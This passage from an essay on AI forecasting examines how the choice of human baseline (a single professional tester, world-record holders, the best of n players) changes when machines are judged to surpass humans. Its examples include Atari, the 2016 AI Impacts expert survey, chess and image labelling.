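Researchers could instead compare the machine's best game with the human's best, but agents play so many games in training that their best scores would include a lot of luck. A milder form of selection also raises scores. Fan and colleagues normally averaged LBC's scores over five training runs and 32 games at a time, which gave a median human-normalised score of 1,666%. When they used the highest scores reached during training, as Badia and colleagues had done for Agent57, the median rose to 1,934%. The number of games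 averaged also varies widely between agents. According to the *Review*, it was 1,000 for MuZero, 50 for Agent57 and 5 for SimPLe.

### Whether the records are sound

Toromanoff and colleagues' table lists each record as a single number, without the playing time or console settings. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the human record is 38 crossings. Rainbow, Go-Explore, GDI and LBC all averaged exactly 34, which suggests that 34 is the most the emulated version allows. The record holder may have played an easier variation of the game, since many Atari cartridges offered several. If so, no agent can beat the record on the benchmark as it stands.

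Some records have also turned out to be false. The best-known case on the Atari 2600 is Dragster, a drag-racing game in which Todd Rogers claimed a time of 5.51 seconds in 1982. Twin Galaxies removed the time in 2018, along with his other scores, after an analysis of the game's code indicated that nobody could finish so quickly. The case shows that an impossible result can stand as a record for 35 years, but it doesn't directly affect the baseline, because Dragster isn't one of the 61 games and Twin Galaxies had removed Rogers's scores before Toromanoff and colleagues made their list.

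The effect of a false record depends on how the scores are combined. One bad entry among 58 would hardly change a median, and it would lower a count of beaten records by one at most. But if a forecast requires a machine to beat every record, a single impossible score makes the forecast certain to fail. If that score were later removed, a machine that had failed on the old list might turn out to have passed on the corrected one.

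Players can still raise genuine records, so a machine that beats a fixed list, such as the one from July 2019, may no longer be better than the best living player. LBC's lead looks fragile in Crazy Climber, where it averaged 233,090 points against a record of 219,900. A person who improved the record by about 6% would take it back. GDI's lead over the record in BattleZone was under 3%. In Star Gunner, however, a person would have to multiply the record by about 13 to overtake LBC.

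The size of a record also depends on how many people have tried to set one. In Name This Game, the record is only about four times as far above random play as the tester's score, and every agent in the table beats the record. It may reflect how few people have competed for it as much as the limit of human skill.

### Fifty-two years of practice

Fan also objected to calling these agents superhuman, even when they beat a record, because they needed so much practice. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, equivalent to 52.7 years of continuous play. The *Review* points out that no person can have practised that long, because the games were not that old. Fan wanted a superhuman agent to learn as efficiently as people do, and proposed a limit of 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play.

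The objection is much weaker against the agents that beat the most records. GDI trained on 200 million frames, or about 930 hours of play, and LBC on a billion, or about 4,600 hours. A person could reach 4,600 hours by playing two and a half hours a day for five years. Some record holders may well have done so, though nobody knows how long most of them practised.

Training time works better as a separate condition than as part of the baseline. World records provide only a score to beat, so a forecaster who wants to know whether machines learn games better than people do has to add a limit on training time.

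## One forecast, two baselines: the 2016 expert survey question on Atari

In 2016, four years before Agent57, a few dozen AI researchers estimated when machines would beat professional testers at Atari games. Their forecast is a good test case because it specifies a human baseline and its main date has passed.

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on how AI may develop, asked the question in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents estimated how soon a machine could "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". A note added that this included games like Frostbite, which require planning and had given DQN trouble. The note cited Mnih and colleagues, so respondents who looked up the reference would have found the single tester, who had two hours of practice per game.

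Respondents were told to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. A working program therefore proves that the task is feasible and suggests that it may already have been feasible some months earlier, but a task can also be feasible when nobody has written a program for it.

### Thirty-nine answers

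Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published the survey's main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. To keep the survey short, they asked each respondent about four randomly chosen tasks out of 32, so only about 40 people considered any one task.

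They also asked about each task in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers for the Atari question were as follows.

| Way of asking | Answers | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Name the year for a given chance | 19 | 10% by 2021, 50% by 2026, 90% by 2031 |
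| Name the chance by a given year | 20 | 50% by 2026, 60% by 2036, 92.5% by 2066 |

Both groups gave an even chance by 2026, which makes that figure more reliable than the others. Only the first group's answers covered 2021, so the 10% figure comes from just 19 people. The groups diverged on later dates, with one giving a 90% chance within 15 years and the other only a 60% chance within 20.

The agreement on 2026 was also somewhat lucky, because the question's wording made a large difference across the full set of 32 tasks. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent gave 28 of them at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years under one wording, but only 16 under the other.

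The published paper gives a slightly earlier date for Atari. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50%. For Atari, that was after 8.8 years, in early 2025. They list 38 answers instead of 39, perhaps because one was unusable.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) got a much later date when they reanalysed the 2016 data in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which also reports a follow-up survey. They fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers, but then took the medians of the curves' shape and scale parameters, partly because a few extreme answers affect a median less. This moved the date for a 50% chance on Atari to late 2033. The same few dozen answers therefore give early 2025 or late 2033, depending on how the analyst combines them. That gap is wider than the six years between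 Agent57 and the simple median of 2026.

### Did Agent57 settle it?

On 1 April 2020, soon after DeepMind announced Agent57, Katja Grace went through the question's wording piece by piece in *Atari early* (Grace 2020). She had helped run the survey.

She was fairly satisfied that the human scores for the 49 games in the 2015 DQN paper met the "professional game testers" condition, since a professional tester had set them. She was less sure about the other eight games but assumed that their scores met a similar standard. She also doubted how good the testers were. The DQN paper didn't suggest that they were top-level players, two hours of practice wasn't much, and she found higher scores for a few of the games in a quick online search. She allowed that the testers' short playing time might explain part of the difference.

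These doubts don't weaken her verdict, because the question was about testers, not good players. The plural "testers" is a bigger problem, because DeepMind had measured only one. Agent57 beat that tester's score at Skiing by about 3%, and no one knows whether it would have beaten a second professional.

Grace thought that Agent57 met the "no game-specific knowledge" condition under most likely meanings of the phrase, though she said that she didn't know the technical details well. DeepMind trained a separate copy of Agent57 for each game, and everything a copy learned about its game came from play. Agent57 therefore qualifies if the phrase was meant only to rule out hints from programmers, but not if it was meant to require one trained program that can play any game.

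The hardest part was "all Atari games", because Agent57 had played 57 games and the console has hundreds. Grace guessed that most respondents had the usual benchmark in mind, or at most the games for the Atari 2600. She also argued that success on the 57 was good evidence about the rest. By her account, most of the 57 came from a sample by Bellemare and colleagues. They started with 381 games listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page, had a single-player mode, ran on the emulator and weren't prototypes or adult-themed. They then drew 50 of those at random.

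This argument is strong for the 123 games. If ten of them had been beyond Agent57, a random draw of 50 would have missed all ten less than 1% of the time. It is weaker for the other 258, which had no chance of being drawn. Grace saw no reason to think that the filters favoured easy games. That seems right, although two-player games may need different skills. She also considered whether eight years of research on one set of games had produced methods that suit only that set, but thought it unlikely that a laboratory would need more than another year to adapt them.

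Finally, she asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of no other problems but suggested waiting a few weeks in case one came up. Overall, she judged it "more likely than not" that the task was already feasible.

The comments on her post were mostly about a poker milestone, not Atari. The survey had asked when a machine could win the World Series of Poker, and commenters disagreed about whether programs that beat professionals at small tables could also beat them in a tournament with nine or ten players per table. Zhang and colleagues later agreed with Grace and counted Agent57 as reaching the Atari milestone.

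### The same dates with a different human

If Grace was right, the milestone was reached about six years before the median forecast date. Agent57's lead at Skiing was narrow, but MEME passed the same scores more convincingly in 2022. Counting from MEME instead, the milestone was still reached four years early, though after 2021, the year by which the experts had given it only a 10% chance. The definition of "feasible" could also make the date earlier. If DeepMind could have built Agent57 within a year in the spring of 2019, the task was feasible then, less than three years after the survey.

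If the question had said "world-record holders" instead of "professional game testers" and the researchers had given the same dates, the forecast would have reached its median date for an even chance, in mid-2026, without coming true. At the last available count, from 2023, the best single agent had beaten 24 of 57 records.

That verdict is uncertain. The count dates from 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. "Feasible" requires only that a leading laboratory could succeed within a year if it tried, and a serious attempt now might go much better. But progress won't help if even one record, such as the 38 crossings in Freeway, is impossible to achieve in the emulator.

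| | Professional tester | World-record holders |
|---|---|---|
| First shown | 2020, or 2022 on a cautious reading | Not shown by 2023 |
| Compared with the median date of 2026 | Four to six years early | Late, as far as anyone has shown |
| How the experts' dates look | Too cautious | About right, or slightly optimistic |

The two columns suggest opposite conclusions about the experts. They underestimated the pace of progress if the baseline is the tester, since they gave about a one-in-ten chance to something that happened within four years. But they did reasonably well if the baseline is the record holders, because they gave even odds of success by 2026, which makes a miss as likely as a success.

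But only the left-hand column fairly tests the respondents' judgement. They answered a question about game testers, and most would presumably have named later dates if AI Impacts had asked about world records. The right-hand column shows what can go wrong when somebody shortens the forecast to "superhuman at Atari by 2026" and a reader later assumes a baseline that the respondents never saw.

Even the fair test is weak evidence that the experts were too cautious. Suppose they said 10% when the real chance of success by 2021 was 50%. Success was then five times as likely as it would have been if they were right, so seeing it favours the view that they were too cautious by a ratio of five to one. That would be worth something if Atari had been the only question, but AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks. A forecaster who correctly gives each of 32 events a 10% chance should expect about three of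 them to happen, and picking out one of those three afterwards makes the forecast look wrong. Grace herself advised waiting for a few more tasks before reading much into the result.

### Thirty-two tasks and many kinds of human

The other milestones provide more evidence, but they don't share a human baseline. The table lists ten of them, with the published paper's forecast of the number of years from 2016 until there is an even chance that each has been achieved.

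| Human baseline | Task for the machine | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Beat them on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 6.6 |
| A novice | Play a random computer game about as well, after less than 10 minutes | 12.4 |
| A bilingual person with no skill at translation | Translate most kinds of text about as well | 8 |
| A typical human | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well | 7.8 |
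| The median clothing-store employee | Fold laundry as well and as fast | 5.6 |
| Professional game testers | Outperform them on all Atari games | 8.8 |
| A team of experts | Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 16.6 |
| The best players | Beat them at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 |
| The best players | Beat them at StarCraft 2 at least half the time | 6 |
| The best human entrants | Do as well in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 |

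Some of the remaining tasks, such as composing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, involve no human score.

A reader of the 2017 paper could easily miss this variety, because the caption to its main chart describes every milestone as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". The chart includes milestones whose baselines are the unskilled translator, the typical transcriber and the median shop employee.

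The dates don't follow the order of the baselines either. The respondents expected machines to beat the best Angry Birds players after three years, but to need more than 12 to match a novice at an unfamiliar computer game. The differences between the tasks affect the dates far more than the differences between the humans, so the table can't show how much a higher baseline would delay the date for a single task.

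The two Atari questions come closest to a direct comparison. Respondents expected machines to beat novices on half the games about two years before they beat testers on all of them. On Grace's reading, machines achieved the harder-sounding task, beating the testers, first. The novice question allowed only 20 minutes of training, or 72,000 frames, while Agent57 used billions of frames on every game. This strict limit kept the novice task from being easy, despite its low human baseline.

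The novice question also included a note that DQN already outperformed professional testers on 47% of games. Mnih and colleagues reported 59%, using a threshold of 75% of the tester's score. The 47% figure fits 23 of the 49 games, presumably those on which DQN beat the tester's full score. So the respondents started from the stricter of two available measures of DQN's performance.

### Scoring the experts

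Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tried to score all 32 forecasts in February 2023 (Levermore, 2023). He judged that machines had reached 10 of the milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts' answers implied about nine. He used only the answers from the group that gave a year for each probability, because the earliest date the other group was asked about was still three years away.

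Levermore couldn't observe what laboratories were able to do, so he looked for public demonstrations. Since "feasible" allows a laboratory almost a year to implement a task, he compared demonstrations up to early 2023 with what the experts had predicted for about a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. He acknowledged that this method probably undercounts feasible tasks. For instance, no machine had publicly beaten the best Angry Birds players, although the experts had given that a 90% chance within six years. Levermore thought the main reason was that no major laboratory had seriously tried.

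Levermore's total matches the experts' forecasts well, but his list of milestones reached differs from Grace's. He counted the Atari milestone as not yet reached, three years after she had judged it probably feasible. A strict reading of "all Atari games" would support him, since DeepMind had tested only 57. Zhang and colleagues judged Atari more generously than Levermore did but found less progress overall. Of the milestones they checked, they counted two as reached by January 2022, compared with about 3.9 implied by the forecasts.

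The disagreement over Atari has a large effect on the experts' score. Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance gets 0.25, and the experts got 0.21.

For Atari, Levermore used a forecast of 10%, the last figure the experts had given before his cut-off. The forecast adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the total with the milestone marked as not reached, but would add 0.9², or 0.81, if it were marked as reached. Averaged over 32 milestones, that difference of 0.80 would raise the experts' score by 0.025 to about 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time.

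Levermore also scored the forecasts as if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times sooner. Both changes made the score worse, at 0.26 and 0.29. Counting Atari as reached would add the same 0.025 to all three scores, so the experts' actual dates would still score better than either alternative.

### Typical or best

Transcription caused a more direct dispute about the human baseline. Levermore counted it as achieved. One reader, independently scoring the same forecasts, had planned to count it as a failure because he thought a machine had to match the best human transcribers, and the best programs clearly didn't. Levermore pointed out that the standard in the question was only what "a typical human" can do. The reader checked, agreed that he had misremembered, and changed his mind.

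The case for success still relied on an inference. Levermore's main evidence was that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, came close to professional transcribers in OpenAI's own tests. He reasoned that a program nearly as good as professionals must be at least as good as a typical person. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had a score for a typical person. Another reader accepted the baseline but objected to the test conditions. The question specified a variety of accents and a noisy environment, and when the reader gave Whisper such a recording, it seemed to do worse than a typical listener would.

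Transcription was another 10% forecast, so it has the same weight as Atari. If Levermore had required machines to match the best transcribers, and so marked the milestone as not reached, the experts' score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.19. Depending on the verdicts on Atari and transcription, the same forecasts can score from 0.19 to 0.24.

The result of the StarCraft 2 question also depended on which top players served as the baseline. It required a machine to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had ranked above 99.8% of players and had beaten professionals. Levermore first counted this as a success, then changed his decision when a reader pointed out that AlphaStar hadn't overtaken the very best. He conceded that "the best human players" could mean professionals in general. The change didn't affect the Brier score, because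 the experts had forecast 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey twice and kept the baselines. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 survey used the same 32 task questions as those of 2016 and 2022, apart from minor edits for accuracy between the first two. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and around 250 answers for each task, so a single Atari forecast no longer depended on 38 people.

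Because the wording stayed the same, researchers can compare the dates directly. Between 2022 and 2023, the even-chance date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. On average, it moved one year earlier.

But AI Impacts also kept every task, including any that machines might already have achieved. In autumn 2023, more than three years after Grace's verdict on Agent57, it still asked AI researchers how long it would take to outperform professional testers at Atari. Someone who agreed with Grace should have answered zero years, but someone who read "all Atari games" literally, or who had never heard of Agent57, could reasonably have named a later date. All these answers go into one average, so a later date for a task like this doesn't necessarily mean respondents expected slow progress.

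It is also unclear how much respondents consider the human baseline. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a new group when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. With both sets of answers combined in the same way, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2058 for the first target and by 2060 for the second, even though the second was easier.

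People may have come to expect slower progress in the meantime, which would have cancelled out the effect of the easier wording. Among 49 people who saw the original wording in both years, the forecast date did move from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people that change could be chance.

Other changes of wording made a far greater difference. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but of being able to take over all occupations only by 2116. Both questions required machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, and an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Since the answers to two questions with the same human baseline can differ by almost 70 years, it would be rash to assume that the 38 people who answered the Atari question in 2016 had considered how skilled a professional games tester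 is.

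## How far a change of baseline moves the date

A forecaster can estimate how much longer machines will need to beat the record holders from the gap between the human scores and the rate at which machines improve. The researchers who answered the Atari question in 2016 were not asked to estimate this delay.

### From a gap in scores to a gap in dates

The crossing date is the first date on which a machine's score reaches a given baseline. Suppose the best machine scores s today and gains r points a year. It reaches a baseline of b1 points after (b1 − s)/r years and a higher baseline of b2 points after (b2 − s)/r years. Subtracting one from the other gives the delay:

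delay = (b2 − b1) / r

The delay caused by choosing a higher baseline does not depend on the machines' current score. If a tester scores 50, the best human scores 80 and machines gain 10 points a year, machines will pass the best human three years after they pass the tester, whether they pass the tester next year or in 2040.

Scores on some benchmarks grow by multiples instead. If the score doubles every d months, the delay is the number of doublings between the baselines times the length of each doubling:

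delay = d × log2(b2 / b1)

On Atari, the scores in this formula must be counted from the random-play score, because that is the zero of the normalised scale. The median world record that Toromanoff and colleagues collected is about 44 times the tester's level, which is about 5.5 doublings. Replacing the tester with the record as the baseline therefore delays the date by 22 months if scores double every 4 months, and by 5.5 years if they double every 12. Both doubling times are assumptions, chosen to show how much the delay depends on them.

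The delay depends on the number of doublings, so even enormous ratios give moderate delays. The Video Pinball record is either 5,050 or 46,000 times the tester's level, depending on which published score for random play is used. With a doubling time of 12 months, the delay is about 12 years for the lower ratio and 15.5 years for the higher one. In Skiing, where the record is only 9% above the tester's level, the delay is about six weeks.

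Real agents haven't improved at a steady rate. Rainbow's median human-normalised score was about 200% in 2017 and Agent57's was 1,933% in 2020, a doubling every nine months. At that rate the median would have reached 4,400%, the level of the median record, within another year. But in 2023 LBC's median, scored in the same way, was 1,934%. Agent57 had trained on about 500 times as many frames as Rainbow, so much of the earlier rise may have come from extra training that later teams didn't try to repeat. When the rate changes like this, a forecaster has to split the gap into stretches, work out the time for each at its own rate, and add the times.

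### The best of how many?

The distance to "the best human" depends on how many humans there are to choose from. If skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best of n people is a fixed number of standard deviations above the average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for it:

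expected best of n ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The expected best result in a group is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 people, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in group size raises the expected best, but by less than the one before. Multiplying these figures by the population's standard deviation and adding its mean converts them to scores, as Gwern explains in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

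Chess has the data for a worked example. Players have Elo ratings based on their results against one another. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. In *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess*, Molas (2023) downloaded the ratings of 114,580 active adult players from the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and found a mean of 1712 and a standard deviation of 321. A survey of players in *The Effect of COVID-19 Confinement in Behavioral, Psychological, and Training Patterns* found a similar standard deviation of 349.

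The date also depends on how fast the machines improve. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at about 800 in 1957 and the program Rybka at 2902 in 2006, a gain of 43 points a year. The 1957 rating is uncertain, but a more reliable one exists for 1984, when a home chess computer led the Swedish ranking of chess programs at 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Rybka's rating comes from the same ranking, and the gain from 1984 to 2006 was 58 points a year.

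| Baseline | Expected rating | Years after the average player, at 43 points a year | At 58 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 2210 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2520 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2750 | 24.2 | 17.9 |

Two organisers could both promise a match against "our best player", with one choosing from ten people and the other from a thousand drawn from the same population. Machines would beat the best of the thousand some 9 to 13 years after beating the best of the ten.

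ChessBase's *What gender gap in chess?* describes the same effect with two imaginary groups that differ only in size, one with 6.1% of the players and the other with the rest. The top rating in the larger group was 153 points higher on average, or roughly three years of machine progress. Researchers disagree about how much of a real gap group size can explain. Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, in *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009), calculated that the larger number of male players accounts for 96% of the difference between the 100 best German men and the 100 best German women. Knapp later put the share at two thirds, as Chassy notes in the *Journal of Expertise*.

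The baseline also depends on whom the organisers count. In *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014) compared the FIDE database with the German federation's as they stood in 2008. Each held about 120,000 players, but their ratings overlapped only where the strongest Germans met the weakest FIDE players. FIDE had at first recorded only players rated above 2200 and had lowered the threshold over the years, while the German federation recorded its members from the start of their careers. The average player in the FIDE database was therefore far stronger than the average player in the German one.

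The bell curve becomes less reliable for very large groups. For all 114,580 players in Molas's data, the formula predicts a best rating of about 3130, but the highest rating any human had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. That error of about 250 points equals four to six years of machine progress. For a whole population, the actual record is more reliable than the formula's estimate.

### The luck of a single tester

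Using one tester avoids the question of how many people to count, but it makes the date depend on who gets the job. Let B be the standard deviation of skill between people, and W the standard deviation of one person's scores from episode to episode. If somebody picks a tester at random and averages m episodes, the typical distance between that average and the population's mean is:

typical error = √(B² + W²/m)

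Only the W part of the error shrinks as the tester plays more. If B and W are both 1, the typical error is 1.41 after one episode, 1.02 after 20 and 1.00 after 1,000. On that assumption, the 20 or so episodes in DeepMind's Atari protocol removed nearly all the noise that more playing could remove, but did not reduce the error from the choice of tester. Ten testers playing two episodes each would also play 20 episodes in total, but the typical error would be 0.39.

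Among rated chess players, the standard deviation is 321 points, which is 7.5 years of progress at 43 points a year or 5.5 years at 58. About one player in three is further than that from the average. A forecast that a machine will beat "a chess player" could come true a decade early or late just because of which player was recruited.

The best of a hundred players is a steadier baseline than one ordinary player. It varies from one group of a hundred to another by only about 0.43 standard deviations, or two to three years in the chess example, according to an approximation from Balakrishnan and colleagues. Organisers who want a repeatable date might therefore prefer a strong baseline from a known number of people to one typical person, although recruiting a hundred people costs much more.

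Image labelling gives a small measured example of this luck. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and in its yearly contest a program got five guesses at each picture's category. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports the scores of five people (the researchers and some friends) who tried the task. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, so the weakest made more than twice as many mistakes as the strongest.

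The best program in the 2010 contest had an error rate of 28.2%, worse than any of the five testers. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images in 2011. AlexNet reached 15.3% in 2012, which beat the median tester but not the strongest, who had an error rate of 11%. GoogLeNet clearly beat that tester in 2014, with 6.7%. So the crossing date could have been 2011 or 2012 with the weakest tester as the baseline, and 2013 or 2014 with the strongest. The five weren't a random sample and had no time limit, so the spread among people in general may be different.

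### Last tasks, moving records and ceilings

The delay formulas cover one task with a fixed baseline. If a forecast requires the machine to pass the baseline on every task, the crossing date is the date it passes the last one. The best-of-n formula applies here too, because the last date is the largest of a set. If the dates for 57 games were independent and followed a bell curve, the last would fall about 2.3 standard deviations after the average. With a standard deviation of three years, that is about seven years.

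Machines can satisfy a rule much earlier if it averages the scores. Fan and colleagues report a mean human-normalised score of 10,077% for LBC, about 100 times the tester's level, although LBC scored lower than the tester in six games.

A higher baseline can also change which task's threshold machines reach last. Suppose machines pass the tester at game A in 2015 and the record in 2024. At game B, where the tester was nearly perfect, they pass the tester in 2020 and the record in 2021. A forecast that requires both games comes true in 2020 with the tester as the baseline and in 2024 with the record. That is a delay of four years, compared with nine years for game A and one for game B, an average of five.

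Human records can rise while machines are catching up. If machines gain r points a year and the record gains g, the time to reach the record is the gap divided by r − g. If g equals r, the machines never reach it. Kasparov's 2851 was still the highest human chess rating in 2006, and Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, a rise of about 4 points a year. Machines gained 43 points a year, so a record rising at 4 would lengthen a 7-year wait to 7.7 years.

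AI Impacts thinks the top human chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because the best players learn from them. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and write that AI has arguably improved human play instead of replacing it.

A ceiling on scores is a worse problem for a forecast than a moving record, because if the highest possible score is below the baseline, no amount of progress will lead to a crossing date. This can happen on Atari when a program has 30 minutes to match a record that took a person several hours. A similar problem arises in a contest with a maximum mark if a human has already earned full marks and the machine has to do better. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that a baseline is out of reach can't reasonably put the chance of a machine passing it above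 80%, however distant the deadline.

### One probability for two questions

When a question doesn't name its baseline, a forecaster has to guess how the resolver will read it. Suppose the question is whether a machine will be "superhuman" at some game by 2030. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the resolver will compare the machine with a tester, and a 30% chance that the comparison will be with the world record. The machine has a 90% chance of beating the tester in time and a 20% chance of beating the record. The probability of a "yes" is:

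0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

69% is correct as a forecast of how the resolver will rule, but it isn't the forecaster's probability for either achievement. Another forecaster could also answer 69% while being sure that the question means the tester and rather less optimistic about the machine.

Forecasters who agree completely about machines can still give different probabilities if they interpret the question differently. Suppose two forecasters both put the probability at 90% under the tester reading and 20% under the other. If one gives the tester reading a weight of 90%, that forecaster should answer 83%, while one who gives it 30% should answer 41%. The question writer could remove this difference by specifying which reading is meant, but more evidence about the machine's abilities would not.

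The ambiguity also makes forecasts less accurate. With a Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who answers 69% should expect 0.21 if all the probabilities above are right. If the question specified the baseline, the forecaster could answer 90% or 20% as appropriate, and the expected score would be 0.11. Nearly half of the expected penalty therefore comes from not knowing the baseline.

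### Five measured crossings

AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to get from beginner level to the top of the human range on several tasks. These times are about the largest delays that changing the baseline could have caused.

| Task | Machines reach beginner level | Machines reach the top human baseline | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956, by 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
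| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Image labelling | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The table's starting dates are less well supported than its end dates. The chess rating of 800 in 1957 comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies partly on a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. AI Impacts calls the program's strength unclear, though it quotes a history of computer draughts in which the program is said to beat novices easily. The date for Go depends on informed guesses, because early Go programs didn't usually play in human tournaments. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) based his starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. He gives the duration as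 about 21 years, though his dates are 20 years apart.

The finishing dates are firmer, but they are based on different kinds of human baseline. In chess, the baseline is the highest rating any person had reached, which was Kasparov's. If the baseline were a match against Kasparov instead, the date would be nine years earlier, because the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. AI Impacts doesn't count that win because a player can win a match without being the stronger player overall. Ratings are imperfect evidence too, since chess programs earn theirs mostly against one another, and a program's 2902 may not mean quite the same as a person's.

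In draughts, the program Chinook played the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook took the title without beating him. AI Impacts concludes that it was close to his level. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and found a way for a program never to lose from the normal starting position. A question about when a machine would be at least as good as any human could reasonably resolve in 1994 or in 2007. If the machine had to beat a perfect human player, the question could never resolve as true.

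The end point for StarCraft is a lower level of human play. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat a player known as MaNa by five games to nil, but he had finished only about 13th in that year's professional circuit. Korzekwa takes this as evidence of a high professional level and notes that the comparison depends on how quickly the program may give commands. AlphaStar did not rank above 99.8% of players until October 2019, as Fortune's *artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game starcraft 2* (2019) reported. It had still not beaten the best human, so the full crossing took more than 20 years, though how much more is unknown.

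The image-labelling case allows a rough check of the formulas. The beginner baseline was the median of the five casual testers, with an error rate of 19%, and the top baseline was a trained annotator, with 5.1%. The best machine error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 4.5% in 2015. The delay between passing the two baselines should be 2.9 years if the rate fell by the same number of points each year, and 3.6 years if it fell by the same proportion. The measured delay was three years, and both estimates fit because the contest was annual. This checks only the shape of the progress, because the rates come from the same years as the crossings.

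Chess is a harder test. In the 27 years to 1984, machine ratings rose from 800 to 1631, or 31 points a year. At that rate, machines would have needed about 40 more years to reach 2851, in the 2020s, but they reached it in 2006. The home computer at the top of the Swedish list in 1984 may not have been the strongest machine of any kind, so the past rate was perhaps a little higher. Even so, an error in the rate can move the date as much as a change of baseline from an average player to a champion.

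For Go, the choice among strong human players hardly changed the date. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol in six months. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used a stricter standard, the program's win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. She added that a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, so it would probably have been better than Ke Jie even if the May version was not. Programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating Ke Jie, and less than two of those years came after their first win against a professional.

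In chess, Kasparov's rating of 2851 is 651 points above a master's 2200. Using the champion rather than a master as the baseline would therefore have moved the forecast date 11 to 15 years later at the rates above. In Go, changing the baseline from a professional to the champion would have moved it by only a few months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds. If that is also true of the effort needed to build a machine at each level, AI should pass quickly from one to the other, and the choice of baseline should rarely move the date much. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues against this, citing the decades machines took to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, but warns that most of its examples are board games.

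AI took three years to cross the human range in image labelling, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's view better. But few people practise that task, and AI Impacts doesn't know how well a highly talented and trained person would do. The crossing would have taken longer against a stronger human, so it may have been short as much because there were no expert human labellers to beat as because AI improved quickly.

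A narrow gap doesn't guarantee a short delay either. On the television quiz Jeopardy!, AI took two or three years to get from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best. Automated systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye started just below expert level but took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. Choosing an expert baseline instead of a nearly expert one could therefore have moved the forecast date by a decade.

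## Annotators, panels and champions: the choice on other benchmarks

The human error rate that researchers usually quote for image labelling comes from a single person, as does the Atari baseline. But other people have since taken the image-labelling test, and the same is true of speech transcription. For these benchmarks, a forecaster can look up when machines passed each human baseline without the delay formulas.

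### Two annotators and a thousand categories

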